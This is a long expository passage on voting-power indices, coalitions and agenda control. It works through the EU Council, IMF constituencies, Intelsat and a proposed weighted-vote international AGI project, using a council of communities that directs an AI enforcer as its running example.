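To recalculate power after a merger, we add up the merged members' votes, keep the threshold and everyone else's votes the same, and count the swings again. When B and C merge, they have 45 votes together, and the council has four members, with 45, 40, 10 and 5 votes. For each member, there are now eight patterns of the others' votes instead of 16. Suppose an instruction needs 51 votes and an amendment needs 67. The table gives the Banzhaf index before and after the merger.

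| Member | Votes | At 51, apart | At 51, merged | At 67, apart | At 67, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 44% | 25% | 42.9% | 50% |
| B and C | 45 | 40% | 41.7% | 38.1% | 50% |
| D | 10 | 12% | 25% | 14.3% | 0 |
| E | 5 | 4% | 8.3% | 4.8% | 0 |

A loses power at 51 because B and C no longer disagree. A had a swing in all eight patterns in which they disagreed, because it could win with whichever of the two was in favour. It has a swing in only three of the eight patterns in which they agree. D and E never had a swing when B and C disagreed, so their chances of deciding a vote double, to 3/8 and 1/8.

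At a quota of 67, A and the bloc can pass a measure together, with 85 votes. Even with D and E, the bloc has only 60 votes without A, and A has only 55 without the bloc. A and the bloc therefore each have a veto, and D and E are null. A's index rises to 50%, but its chance of deciding a vote falls from 9/16 to 1/2.

The alliance therefore helps D when the council votes on instructions and hurts it when the council votes on amendments. B and C can form it without anyone's permission and without changing the charter's weights or thresholds. Drafters should probably calculate power for the most likely alliances as well as for separate members. Requiring four of the five communities as well as 67 votes, as described earlier, would give D and E some protection, because A, B and C would still need one of them.

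### Why a pair's power adds up

The absolute Banzhaf value of a two-member bloc always equals the sum of its members' separate values. B and C each had 5/16 at a threshold of 51, so their bloc has 5/8.

To see why, suppose everyone else's votes are fixed and B and C can change the result by both switching from no to yes. If B switches first, the result changes exactly once, so exactly one of the two switches is a swing. The same is true if C switches first. Each swing of the bloc therefore corresponds to two swings that B and C had separately. Since the merged council has half as many voting patterns, the bloc's probability of a swing is the sum of B's and C's separate probabilities.

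Felsenthal and Machover (2000) point out in *Annexations and Alliances* that the rule doesn't extend to blocs of three. If D joins the bloc of B and C, the bloc gains the value D has after B and C merge, which may differ from the value D had before. With a quota of 51, D's value after the merger is 3/8, so the bloc of three has 5/8 + 3/8 = 1. It has 55 votes and is a dictator, although its members' separate values added up to only 13/16. With a quota of 67, D is null after the merger and adds nothing, so the bloc of three has 1/2, compared with 11/16 for its members separately.

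### France and Germany

Kovács and colleagues also calculate what would happen in the Council of the European Union if certain states always voted together. A bloc has its members' combined population but still counts as several states. The table's "apart" columns show the sum of the members' separate indices.

| Bloc | States | Population | Banzhaf, apart | Banzhaf, bloc | Shapley-Shubik, apart | Shapley-Shubik, bloc |
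|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and Germany | 2 | 34.0% | 22.29% | 18.35% | 31.74% | 41.09% |
| France, Germany and Poland | 3 | 42.2% | 28.50% | 21.74% | 38.38% | 49.60% |
| The six founding members | 6 | 53.9% | 39.68% | 37.99% | 50.29% | 58.64% |
| Poland, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia | 4 | 14.0% | 14.33% | 14.93% | 13.02% | 14.36% |
| Denmark, Sweden, Finland and the Baltic states | 6 | 6.3% | 13.42% | 14.95% | 9.00% | 10.72% |

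When France and Germany vote together, they appear to lose power on the Banzhaf index and gain it on the other. The Banzhaf loss comes from converting swings into shares. The bloc's chance of deciding a vote is exactly the sum of the two countries' separate chances, as it is for any pair. Its share falls because the other 25 states' combined chances rise by about 28%, judging by the published shares.

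The other states gain power because the bloc often brings a proposal close to the population threshold. When France and Germany vote yes together, they supply 34% of the population, and the other states' coin flips add 33% on average. The total of 67% is just above the required 65%, so the other states' votes often matter. France and Germany both vote yes half the time as a bloc, but only a quarter of the time if each tosses its own coin.

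The Shapley-Shubik index is not rescaled in this way, so its rise reflects a real gain in that model. Without France and Germany, the other states have 66% of the population, barely enough to pass anything. The bloc therefore nearly has a veto, though neither country comes close to one alone. The Shapley-Shubik index gives this near-veto much more weight than the Banzhaf index does, as with A's veto at a threshold of 67.

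The 41.09% figure is a little too high because Kovács and colleagues leave out the rule that a proposal passes if fewer than four states fail to support it. This rule matters more for a bloc than for single states, because it prevents France and Germany from blocking a proposal with just one other state. Including it would lower the bloc's index to about 38.5%, still well above 31.7%.

The two indices also disagree about whether Poland, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia (the Visegrád four) are stronger than Germany when they vote together. The four rank above Germany on the Banzhaf index but below it on the Shapley-Shubik index. Napel noted that the indices can't disagree about this ranking when there is a single set of weights, but the Council counts both states and people. The bloc has four states and 14% of the population, while Germany is one state with 19%, and the Banzhaf index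 gives more importance to the number of states.

Single states never cause this conflict, because each counts once and a larger population can only help. The six northern states in the table are a more extreme case. They have a third of Germany's population, and as a bloc they rank first on the Banzhaf index but fourth on the Shapley-Shubik index.

### When does every member of a bloc gain?

A powerful bloc is little use to a member that cannot influence how it votes. Felsenthal and Machover therefore give each bloc an internal voting rule and multiply two probabilities:

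member's power = its absolute Banzhaf value inside the bloc × the bloc's absolute Banzhaf value in the council

This is the calculation used earlier for a resident of a community that votes as a block.

An alliance of two never makes both members more powerful by this measure. If the bloc votes yes only when both agree, or when either wants to, each member has a value of 1/2 inside it and ends up with the average of their original values. Otherwise, one member decides the bloc's vote and the other has no power. On instructions, B and C would each keep the 5/16 they start with. On amendments, B would fall from 5/16 to 1/4 and C would rise from 3/16 to 1/4. Germany would likewise lose influence to France. If the Council were dividing a prize, however, the two could share the gain that the Shapley-Shubik index shows, so that both benefit.

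A bloc's internal rule also affects the power of voters outside it. If B and C vote yes only when both agree, their bloc votes yes a quarter of the time instead of half. E's chance of deciding an instruction is then 3/16 instead of 1/8. Researchers who publish figures for blocs, including Kovács and colleagues, usually treat the bloc as a single voter equally likely to vote yes or no. Felsenthal and Machover criticise an earlier study of the EU for doing this.

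Three members can all gain by forming a bloc. In one of Felsenthal and Machover's examples, six members have one vote each and a decision needs four, so each member has a value of 5/16. Three of them form a bloc and decide its position by majority. The bloc's value is 7/8, slightly less than the 15/16 its members had in total. But each member has a value of 1/2 inside the bloc and therefore 7/16 in the council, up from 5/16. They gain because two of them can now direct three votes. Each outsider's value falls from 5/16 to 1/8. If the bloc required unanimity instead, its members would have only 7/32 each, so joining would not be worthwhile.

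B, C and D could use the same method to control the enforcer. Suppose they agree to settle every instruction by majority among themselves and then cast all 55 of their votes together. If C and D want an instruction that A, B and E oppose, it passes, even though the opponents hold 70 of the 100 votes. Each of the three allies now has a value of 1/2, up from 5/16 for B and C and 3/16 for D, while A's value falls to 0 despite its 40 votes.

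This alliance may not last, because A and E have no power under it and would lose nothing by making B a better offer. They could propose a bloc that votes yes whenever B and at least one of them favor doing so. This bloc would have 70 votes and would also decide every instruction. B's value would rise from 1/2 to 3/4, and A and E would each have 1/4. B, C and D would not want to extend their pact to amendments either, because at 67 votes it would give each of them 1/4, which is less than B has alone.

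A bloc can also have more power than its members have separately and still leave at least one of them worse off. Felsenthal and Machover consider an alliance of Germany, the Netherlands and Luxembourg in the 15-member EU of the late 1990s. The alliance's value would be 0.1975, compared with a combined 0.1951 for the three separately. For nobody to lose, Germany would need a value of more than 1/2 inside the bloc, the Netherlands more than 1/4 and Luxembourg more than zero. No voting rule for three members meets all three conditions.

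Critics of power indices have argued that countries would never form some of the blocs that researchers study. Garrett and Tsebelis asked in 1999 why Italy, Spain, Portugal and Greece would vote together if this cut their combined share of the Banzhaf index from about 32% to 25%. Felsenthal and Machover reply that a falling share does not show whether a member has lost influence. The bloc's absolute Banzhaf value would be 0.356, while its members' separate values add up to 0.325. All four countries would gain if Italy and Spain had two votes each inside the bloc, Portugal and Greece had one each, and a decision needed four votes. Italy's value would rise from 0.113 to 0.178, and Greece's from 0.059 to 0.089.

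All this assumes that the members join voluntarily. If A takes over E's votes by purchase or conquest, E's influence no longer counts and A's absolute value cannot fall. At a threshold of 51, A's value would rise from 11/16 to 12/16.

### A single European seat at the IMF

The internal rule would also matter a great deal if the EU's members replaced their separate IMF seats with a joint one. Leech and Leech (2005), in *Voting Power Implications of a Unified European Representation at the IMF*, analyse this plan for the Board of Governors. The EU then had 25 members, including Britain, which together held 31.9% of the votes. In the main version, the joint seat gives up nearly half of these votes to match the United States, leaving each with 20.1% of the new, smaller total.

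For decisions by simple majority, the United States' chance of deciding a vote falls from 76% to 50%, and its Banzhaf index from 24.5% to 16.7%. All the other countries outside the EU gain. Japan's chance rises from 17% to 28%, and even the smallest members' chances rise by about a third. Their gain is largest when the EU and the United States have equal votes.

A simpler council shows why. If one member has 20 votes and 80 others have one each, the large member decides 97% of votes under majority rule and each small member decides 0.7%. If two members have 20 votes each and 60 others have one each, each large member decides 50% and each small member 5%. When the two large members disagree, their votes cancel out and the small members decide the outcome.

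How much power each EU country gains or loses depends on how the EU countries decide their joint position. The table divides each country's power under the single seat by its power under separate seats, so 1 means no change.

| Rule inside the EU bloc | Germany | Belgium | Estonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of current IMF votes | 1.47 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Majority by population | 1.50 | 0.44 | 3.20 |
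| Majority by square root of population | 1.07 | 0.98 | 18.73 |
| One country, one vote | 0.49 | 1.34 | 68.70 |
| Treaty of Nice rules | 0.17 | 0.21 | 3.63 |

If the members keep their IMF votes inside the bloc, all 25 gain power, even though the bloc has far fewer votes than they had separately. With square-root weights, only Belgium loses power, and only slightly. Under the Nice rules, Germany would lose more than four-fifths of its power, because the high thresholds make it hard for the bloc to agree on anything. A country's attitude to the plan could therefore depend more on the bloc's internal voting rule than on how many votes the bloc receives.

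The United States would lose influence over ordinary decisions but keep its veto over those that need 85% of the votes. The EU seat would have a veto over those decisions too. The plan might not need formal American agreement, since it mainly requires the EU countries to coordinate and reduce their own quotas.

Petróczy describes a 2005 study by Strand and Rapkin in which a united Europe could rival or overtake the United States on the Executive Board. Other regional blocs seem less promising. In the same study, Asian countries could not match American power even as a group, unless they joined a wider bloc such as APEC, which the United States would dominate.

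### Control inside an IMF constituency

The IMF's constituencies already vote as blocs, since each director casts all of a constituency's votes. In *Voting Power in the Bretton Woods Institutions*, Leech and Leech calculate what would happen if every constituency decided its position by a majority of its members' votes. They find that 41 countries would have no power within their constituencies, usually because another member has a majority of the votes.

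Some countries are null even in groups without any such member. Spain, Mexico and Venezuela shared a constituency with Costa Rica, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras and Nicaragua. Any two of the three large members had a majority, and none of the three could reach a majority with only the five small members, so the five were null, like the small communities in Nassau County. Estonia was null in the Nordic and Baltic group at the IMF, but not at the World Bank, where the votes were slightly different.

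These results show what would happen if the constituencies voted formally. In practice they have no official voting rule, and a director may listen to countries that could never outvote the largest member.

In 1977, Guillermo Owen proposed a different way to divide a bloc's power. He adapted the Shapley-Shubik index to groups that exist before the voting starts, which he called a priori unions. Members still join a coalition one at a time, but those in the same union join consecutively. In effect, the unions bargain with each other, and then the members of each union bargain over its share. A member's position within its union depends on what it could contribute to the other unions without its partners.

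Suppose that B and C form a union and an amendment needs 67 votes. The union is pivotal when A joins before it, which happens in half of the orders. Usually B and C are equally likely to complete the majority. But if only A and E have joined, B's 25 votes are enough and C's 20 are not, so B is pivotal whichever of the two joins first. B's index is 29.2% and C's is 20.8%, compared with 20% and 11.7% if they act separately. Both gain by Owen's measure, but B loses influence by Felsenthal and Machover's. Owen's method concerns how an alliance shares its proceeds, while Felsenthal and Machover's concerns how it decides its vote.

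*Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* applies Owen's two stages to the IMF's constituencies as of March 2025. It combines them with an index that counts only the winning coalitions with the fewest members, on the assumption that nobody wants to share power more widely than necessary. At a 50% threshold, as few as nine countries can pass a decision on the Board of Governors, and as few as seven constituencies can do so on the Executive Board. Of the 188 countries in the study, 77 have some power on the Board of Governors and 38 have some on the Executive Board.

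Voting in groups changes the ranking considerably. The United States, Japan, China and Germany each have almost four times as much power on the Executive Board as France or Britain, although the six have similar power on the Board of Governors. Spain, Mexico, Colombia and Guatemala are among the ten most powerful countries on the Executive Board, even though Guatemala ranks 83rd by votes.

These figures probably exaggerate how many countries are powerless. In the council of five, the smallest coalitions that can pass an instruction are A with B and A with C. The index would therefore give A 50%, B and C 25% each, and D nothing, although D has three swings.

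Guatemala's high rank is also hard to reconcile with Leech and Leech's calculation that it has no power inside its group. The difference seems to come from Owen's assumption that a member can offer its votes without its partners. If six other constituencies are only slightly short of a majority, Guatemala's few votes could fill the gap just as well as Spain's many. But a director has to cast the whole group's votes together, so Guatemala can't make this offer in a vote. It might have some leverage when countries choose their constituencies, though much less than its rank suggests.

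### Splitting a member

Breaking up a bloc can increase its members' total power, just as forming one can reduce it. Suppose one member has three votes, another has two, and a decision needs four. Each has a veto, so each has half of the Banzhaf index. If the member with three votes splits into three independent members with one vote each, those three together have 60% of the index. This is one of Felsenthal and Machover's examples in reverse.

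Splitting into two is different, because the sum rule keeps the total absolute value the same. But a large community could still gain from splitting if the council also counts heads. If it could split on paper, keep its votes and take a second place in the headcount, the protection for small communities would soon weaken. A charter with a headcount therefore needs a rule on when a new community counts as a separate member.

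## How preferences and control of proposals decide who is pivotal

B and C would make an odd alliance if B wanted strict enforcement and C wanted hardly any. The power indices can't show this, because they leave out what the members want. Preferences also explain why Italy's swing on the Mercosur agreement gave it bargaining power and Germany's did not. If we know the members' aims, we can often work out whose vote decides a question. But the outcome may depend even more on who drafts the proposal, and the drafter need not have any votes.

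### Five communities on a line

Suppose the council has to set a grace period, the number of days a community gets to correct a rule breach before the enforcer steps in. A shorter period means stricter enforcement. Each community has a favourite length and prefers whichever option is closer to it.

| | B | D | A | E | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite grace period (days) | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
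| Votes | 25 | 10 | 40 | 5 | 20 |
| Running total from the strict end | 25 | 35 | 75 | 80 | 100 |
| Running total from the permissive end | 100 | 75 | 65 | 25 | 20 |

A proposal for a shorter period gains B's support first, then D's, then A's. A proposal for a longer one gains C's support first, then E's, then A's. With a threshold of 51, A completes the majority in both cases. If any member can make proposals, the council should settle on A's 50 days, as in the earlier example of the notice period.

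The indices give A about 45% of the power and B and C 20% each, but on this question only A is ever pivotal. These results are consistent because the Shapley-Shubik index averages over all 120 possible orders, and this question involves only one of them.

With a threshold of 67, the pivotal member depends on the direction of the change. B, D and A have 75 votes for a shorter period, so A is still pivotal for tightening the rules. C, E and A have only 65 votes for a longer period, so they need D, which has 10 votes and is therefore pivotal for loosening the rules.

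This leaves a range of policies that nobody can change. If the grace period is 40 days, B and D want a shorter one but have only 35 votes, and A, E and C want a longer one but are two votes short. The same is true of any period from 30 to 50 days. A 31-day rule is as hard to change as a 49-day one, so whoever sets the first rule may have more influence than any later majority. A higher threshold widens the range, and at 85 votes the council can't change any period between 10 and 90 days.

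### The sole right to draft

Suppose only one person or body may draft proposals, and the council can only accept or reject them. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) introduced the standard model of this situation.

Say the grace period is 20 days and the drafter wants it to be as long as possible. With a threshold of 51, the drafter needs A's support. A's favourite is 50 days, so A prefers anything between 20 and 80 days to the present rule. The drafter proposes 79 days, and A, E and C pass the proposal with 65 votes. A's vote was decisive, but the new rule is only one day closer to A's favourite than the old one.

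In general, if the present rule is *q* and the pivotal member's favourite is *m*, that member accepts anything between *q* and 2*m* − *q*. The drafter chooses the point in this range that it likes best. A drafter that wants 70 days gets 70. The further the present rule is from what the pivotal member wants, the more the drafter can get.

A threshold of 67 limits the drafter more. D is then pivotal for any proposal to lengthen the period and accepts anything under 40 days, so the drafter can get at most 39. If the present rule is between 30 and 50 days, the drafter can't change it.

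A drafter that prefers 20 days or fewer does best by proposing nothing. Four communities with 75 votes want a longer period, but they have no proposal to vote on. Requiring the drafter to make a proposal when asked would help only a little, because the drafter could propose a trivial change.

Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, lists the information these forecasts need: the drafter's preferences, the voters' preferences, the rules, whether voters look ahead, and what each participant knows. If the drafter misjudges A and proposes 85 days, the proposal fails. A therefore has reason to hide how much it would accept. If the drafter can return with a better offer next week, A may also reject a proposal it prefers to the present rule.

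### The European Commission's proposals

The European Commission has this kind of control over some EU laws. Under the "consultation procedure", the Council can accept a Commission proposal by qualified majority but can amend it only unanimously. The Commission can't keep an issue off the agenda, because it has to make a proposal if the Council asks for one.

Garrett and Tsebelis (1996), in *An institutional critique of intergovernmentalism*, use a model with seven governments, evenly spaced by how much European integration they want, from government 1 (the least) to government 7 (the most). Each has one vote, and a proposal needs five votes to pass. The present policy is the one government 1 likes best, and the Commission wants more integration than any government does.

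If decisions needed unanimity, government 1 would block any change. If five votes are enough, the Commission needs governments 3 to 7, so government 3 is pivotal. Government 3 is as far from government 5's favourite policy as from the present one, so the Commission proposes a policy just short of 5's favourite, which government 3 accepts. Government 3 can't move the proposal closer to its own position, because an amendment would need all seven votes. The Commission loses this advantage where the Council decides unanimously, because amending a proposal is then no harder than passing it.

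A dispute over car exhausts in 1989 followed a similar pattern, except that the European Parliament set the terms. The Council had agreed on a weaker standard for small cars than the Parliament wanted. The Parliament threatened to reject the law unless the Commission accepted its stricter amendments, and the Commission gave in. The Council could not amend the new text because at least three governments agreed with the Parliament. It could have let the law fail, but this would have divided the European car market. According to an account that Garrett and Tsebelis quote, a "reluctant majority" adopted the stricter standard, which could add about £300 to the price of a small car.

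Napel and Widgrén note in *Strategic vs. Non-strategic Voting Power in the EU Council of Ministers* that the consultation procedure now applies mainly to competition law. Most EU laws go through a procedure that gives the Parliament a much larger role.

### If the AI or its operator drafts

A council might well ask the AI enforcer, or the company that runs it, to draft its proposals, because the system would have the detailed rules and could check a draft for contradictions. It would have no votes, so its power would be zero on every index. But with a threshold of 51 and a current grace period of 20 days, it could get the council to adopt any period from 21 to 79 days. A system with records of every past vote and negotiation might also estimate the communities' limits better than a human drafter.

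This would be true even if the AI carried out every valid decision perfectly. The communities could still choose only between the present rule and one draft. The most direct remedy is to let members amend a draft with the same number of votes needed to pass it. A could then replace 79 days with 50.

The danger is greater if the drafter can keep making new proposals. Suppose the enforcer collects 100 units in fines, which the communities share in proportion to their votes, and its operator drafts changes to this division. Each change needs 51 votes.

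| | A | B | C | D | E | Operator | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 0 | |
| First proposal | 41 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 6 | 42 | A, D and E: 55 |
| Second proposal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 86 | B, C and D: 55 |
| Third proposal | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 97 | A and C: 60 |

Every community that votes for a proposal gains one unit from it, yet after three votes the operator has almost everything. Foresight doesn't protect the communities, although one would expect it to make them refuse the first offer. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) proves that in a model where voters look ahead and the drafter can't commit to later proposals, the drafter still gets its favourite outcome wherever the process starts.

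The theorem depends on strong assumptions. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2023), a set of slides on the same work, specifies an odd number of voters who decide by simple majority and know one another's preferences. The theorem also requires a wide range of possible policies, such as the different ways to divide money. It can't hold for the grace period alone, because no proposal can beat 50 days once that is the rule. Still, a charter should probably limit how often a drafter can reopen the same question. With a single proposal, the operator in the example could take at most 42 units.

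### The dispute over power indices

Garrett and Tsebelis developed their model as part of an attack on power indices, which they think are useless for understanding EU decisions. They first object that the indices leave out preferences. There are 21 ways to choose five governments out of seven, and the indices give all seven equal power. But governments 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 would never pass a proposal without 5, since any change that attracts both 4 and 6 also attracts 5. Garrett and Tsebelis therefore count only the three coalitions of neighbours: 1 to 5, 2 to 6, and 3 to 7. The three central governments belong to all three coalitions, while 1 and 7 belong to one each. Real governments had lasting positions too. Britain had as many votes as Germany at the time, but most observers thought it was isolated.

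Their second objection is that the indices ignore procedure, above all the power to make proposals that are hard to amend. In *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?* (1999), Garrett and Tsebelis repeat both objections and argue that no refinement of the indices can deal with the second.

Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, find a flaw in the count of coalitions. If the governments voting yes must be neighbours, those voting no should be too. This rules out the coalition of 2 to 6, because governments 1 and 7, at opposite ends, could not both oppose a proposal that everyone in between supports. In the two coalitions that remain, the pivotal members are 5 and 3, as in the analysis of pivots on a line.

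Their main reply, however, is that the indices have a different purpose. Lane and Berg (1999), in *Relevance of Voting Power*, defend them as a way to analyse constitutional rules. Felsenthal and Machover agree and say that a constitution shouldn't favour or penalise members for their present views, which may soon change. Britain and Spain might be at opposite extremes on fishing but close together on another issue.

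Leech (2003) similarly argues in *The Utility of the Voting Power Approach* that basing voting weights on alliances would seem arbitrary and would not help decide how many votes a new member should have. Under such a rule, the EU might give France fewer votes for often siding with Germany, and Britain more for its independence. Leech also shows that the inventors of the indices never meant them as forecasts. Shapley and Shubik suggested using them as a norm, so that departures from it would reveal features such as political solidarity or regional factions.

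In the council of five, a single change of government can make a forecast out of date. Suppose a new government in A wants a grace period of 5 days instead of 50. The order is now A, B, D, E, C, and B is pivotal from both ends at a threshold of 51. If members can propose freely, the council moves from 50 days to 10. No member's index has changed, because the votes and the threshold are the same.

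This is a convincing defence of the indices as tools for designing rules, but accepting it means granting much of what Garrett and Tsebelis say about prediction. Napel likewise accepts that a priori power may be of little help in forecasting a particular vote. It isn't obvious how to model ignorance of the members' preferences, either. In *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices* (1999), Garrett and Tsebelis object that the results depend on how one divides the possible states of the world. The disagreements between the two main indices support this objection. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi also found that real elections don't look like coin flips.

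The argument from changing preferences is also weaker for communities founded around shared values. The governments represented in Brussels change, but a kibbutz and a free-market colony may disagree about property for generations. The drafters of a charter would be unwise to ignore preferences altogether on such questions.

### Power as influence on the outcome

Felsenthal and Machover want a single method that starts with the voting rule and adds whatever is known about preferences. They saw promise in a measure that Steunenberg, Schmidtchen and Koboldt proposed in 1999, based on how close the outcome is, on average, to each member's favourite outcome.

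Napel and Widgrén (2002), in *Strategic Power Revisited*, object that this measures success rather than power. Luxembourg was a null player in the early European Community, but its views were similar to those of Belgium and the Netherlands, so it would score well without having had any influence.

Napel and Widgrén instead measure a member's influence by how far the outcome would move if that member's favourite moved slightly. In the earlier example of a 20-day grace period, with a threshold of 51 and a drafter that wants 90 days, the outcome is just under 80 days. If A's favourite rose from 50 days to 51, the outcome would rise to just under 82, twice as far as A's favourite moved. Small changes in what the other communities want would make no difference. If the drafter wanted 70 days, it would get 70, and A would have no influence by this measure even though the proposal would still need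 its vote.

Napel and Widgrén measure a priori power by averaging this effect over many possible sets of preferences. The Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik measures are special cases in which members vote yes or no on a fixed proposal. In one of Napel and Widgrén's examples, a drafter needs four of five equal votes, the present policy is at one end of the line, and every favourite is equally likely to be anywhere on it. Moving the drafter's favourite by one unit moves the outcome by 0.625 units on average, compared with 0.15 units for a voter's favourite.

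Their study of the consultation procedure applies the method to the EU's 27 governments and compares the Treaty of Nice's voting rule with the Lisbon rule, which makes proposals easier to pass. In one version, the Commission's position is independent of the governments' positions, and in the other it matches the middle government's. The table shows how often a small change in the preferences of a government, or of the Commission, would change the outcome.

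| | Nice | Lisbon |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Commission: a government matters | 30% | 29% |
| Independent Commission: the Commission matters | 17% | 27% |
| Commission in the middle: a government matters | 35% | 25% |
| Commission in the middle: the Commission matters | 20% | 46% |

In most of the remaining cases, the present policy stays in place. The Lisbon rule lets more proposals through, but the added influence goes to the Commission, not the governments. The absolute Banzhaf value rises for all 27 governments, which wrongly implies that they gain influence. It is therefore a poor guide to the effect of changing the threshold when an outsider controls the drafting.

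The usual indices can be much more accurate about the governments' shares of power relative to one another. Under the Lisbon rule with an independent Commission, every government's strategic share is within 1% of its Shapley-Shubik index, while the Banzhaf index is much further off. But if the Commission is in the middle, Malta's strategic share is 63% below its Shapley-Shubik index and Germany's is 14% above. Small states are usually pivotal near the middle of the line, where the Commission can often pass exactly what it wants, so their pivotal votes don't affect the content. Under the Nice rules, the Shapley-Shubik index is within 1% of the strategic shares in this version and within 8% in the other.

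### Designing a charter and forecasting capture

The a priori measures are the better basis for choosing weights and thresholds in a charter that has to last, if any member can propose and amend. If someone else drafts the proposals, the designers should include the drafter in the model, as Napel and Widgrén do.

Forecasting capture by communities whose aims we already know requires their positions, the present rule, the threshold and the identity of the drafter. Suppose the grace period is 20 days and E wants 70. E has only 5 votes and 4% of the Banzhaf index, but if it gains control of the drafting system, it can propose 70 days and pass the proposal with the votes of A and C. E could also get this rule by buying A's 40 votes, but that would be far more visible.

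Napel and Widgrén acknowledge that their model restrictively assumes preferences that lie on a single line and are commonly known, and that it leaves out vote trading. For instance, B might accept a longer grace period in return for a stricter limit on smoke, and D would then no longer be pivotal for loosening the rules. Testing a charter against several plausible orders of the communities and several possible drafters would be safer than relying on one forecast.

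## Which coalitions could instruct an AI enforcer or amend its rules

No council commands an AI enforcer yet, but Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes something fairly close. Under this plan, a group of countries would jointly build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. They would decide how it should behave by weighted vote. The plan includes a draft treaty, so we can work out which coalitions could direct the system and which could change its rules. The same analysis of A, B, C, D and E shows that a high threshold for amendments gives little protection if the charter allows an easier way to get the same result.

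### Votes in proportion to investment

The project would have nine founding members. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to making advanced chips. Members would agree not to train the most advanced models outside the project. Votes would follow equity:

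| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

A country outside the project is in good standing if it has not attacked a member or trained very large models without permission. Companies and individuals that buy equity would share in the profits, but only countries could vote.

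Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could take them alone, and every other member would be null. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. They include:

- which company builds the AI
- limits on its model spec, the document that sets out how it should behave
- when to deploy a model
- when to release its weights (the numbers that training produces, which have nothing to do with voting weights)
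- whether to refuse a country membership or declare it not in good standing
- amendments to the treaty

In the plan's summary, two-thirds of the founders must also agree to a major decision. The draft treaty omits this condition, which makes a large difference.

### How American control of Intelsat changed

The plan borrows heavily from Intelsat, a satellite organisation that the United States chose to share even though it could have done without it. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States first dominated Intelsat and then gave up much of its control.

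Under the interim treaty of 1964, votes followed estimated telephone traffic. Domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres counted too, which helped the United States because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. It started with 60.1% of the votes by Forethought's figures. A 17% cap on the quotas of later members was meant to keep it above 50.5%. (The starting share was probably closer to 61%, since cutting 60.1% by 17% leaves slightly less than half.)

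The United States could therefore win any ordinary vote alone. The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists 14 matters that needed more votes, including budgets, contracts, satellite launches and the manager's pay. On these, the combined vote in favour had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5 percentage points. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed some European support. But if 60 days passed without a decision, the margin for some of these matters dropped to 8.5 points, which those three could supply.

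Suppose that the Europeans, who had about 31%, had voted as one bloc and the other three members as another. For the first 60 days, the United States and Europe would each have had a veto and half of the Banzhaf index, and the smaller bloc could never have changed the outcome. After that, Europe would have lost its veto because the United States could pass a decision with either bloc. The United States would then have had 60% of the index and each bloc 20%. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously, and according to Forethought, Britain had made sure that European countries were free to vote separately.

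The permanent treaty, which took effect in 1973, capped any member's share at 40% of the votes on the Board of Governors and divided the excess equally among the other governors. Under the text in the United Nations Treaty Series (1981), a substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, whatever their share of the votes. With 40%, the United States could block the first route alone but needed three other governors to block the second, so in nine years it had lost both its power to decide alone and its veto.

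Forethought explains that the United States accepted this because it cared most about the early choices, especially the type of satellite. American negotiators expected their technological lead to shrink anyway, so they traded later influence for speed and early control.

That trade may be a poor guide for AGI. The draft treaty calls for a permanent agreement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first, so the members might renegotiate only after AGI exists. By then the United States might no longer need its allies' chips or consent. Forethought also notes that if American dominance grows, the United States may be less willing to promise influence later. The other founders would be wise to secure their protections at the start.

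### Two-thirds of which votes?

The draft treaty gives companies equity without votes, so the meaning of a two-thirds majority depends on whether their equity counts toward the total. If only equity held by countries counts, and companies buy the whole 23%, the United States has 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5%. It could then pass every major decision alone, including amendments to the treaty. Companies would need to buy at least 22 of the 23 points for this to happen.

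The United States would have the same 67.5% on the first day, before anyone had bought any of the 23%. The 10% for countries in good standing may carry no votes, which seems possible because the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. In that case, the United States would start with 78% of the votes and would still have two-thirds if companies bought 12 of the 23 points.

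The treaty could instead require two-thirds of all equity, whoever holds it. Equity owned by companies would then have the same effect as a no vote, as absent members' votes do when the IMF requires 85%. The United States would need another 14.7 percentage points. The eight other founders together hold 15, so if their shares are equal, all eight would have to agree. But a new member that bought 15% of the equity could provide the needed votes instead. China, which the plan encourages to join, could in principle buy that much. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China could then change the model spec or the treaty itself even if every other founder objected.

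### Six founders out of nine

The condition in the summary would prevent all of this. Two-thirds of nine founders is six, so the United States would need five of the other eight. If we assume for simplicity that only the founders vote, the United States has 52 of the 67 points. That is enough for two-thirds of the votes, so only the requirement for six founders constrains it.

The United States has a swing whenever at least five of the other eight vote yes, which happens in 93 of the 256 patterns. Another founder has a swing when the United States and exactly four of the remaining seven vote yes, which happens in 35.

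| | Votes alone | With six of nine founders: chance of deciding a vote | Banzhaf index | Shapley-Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100% | 36% | 24.9% | 44.4% |
| Each other founder | 0 | 14% | 9.4% | 6.9% |

As at the IMF, the Shapley-Shubik index gives the American veto much more weight than the Banzhaf index does.

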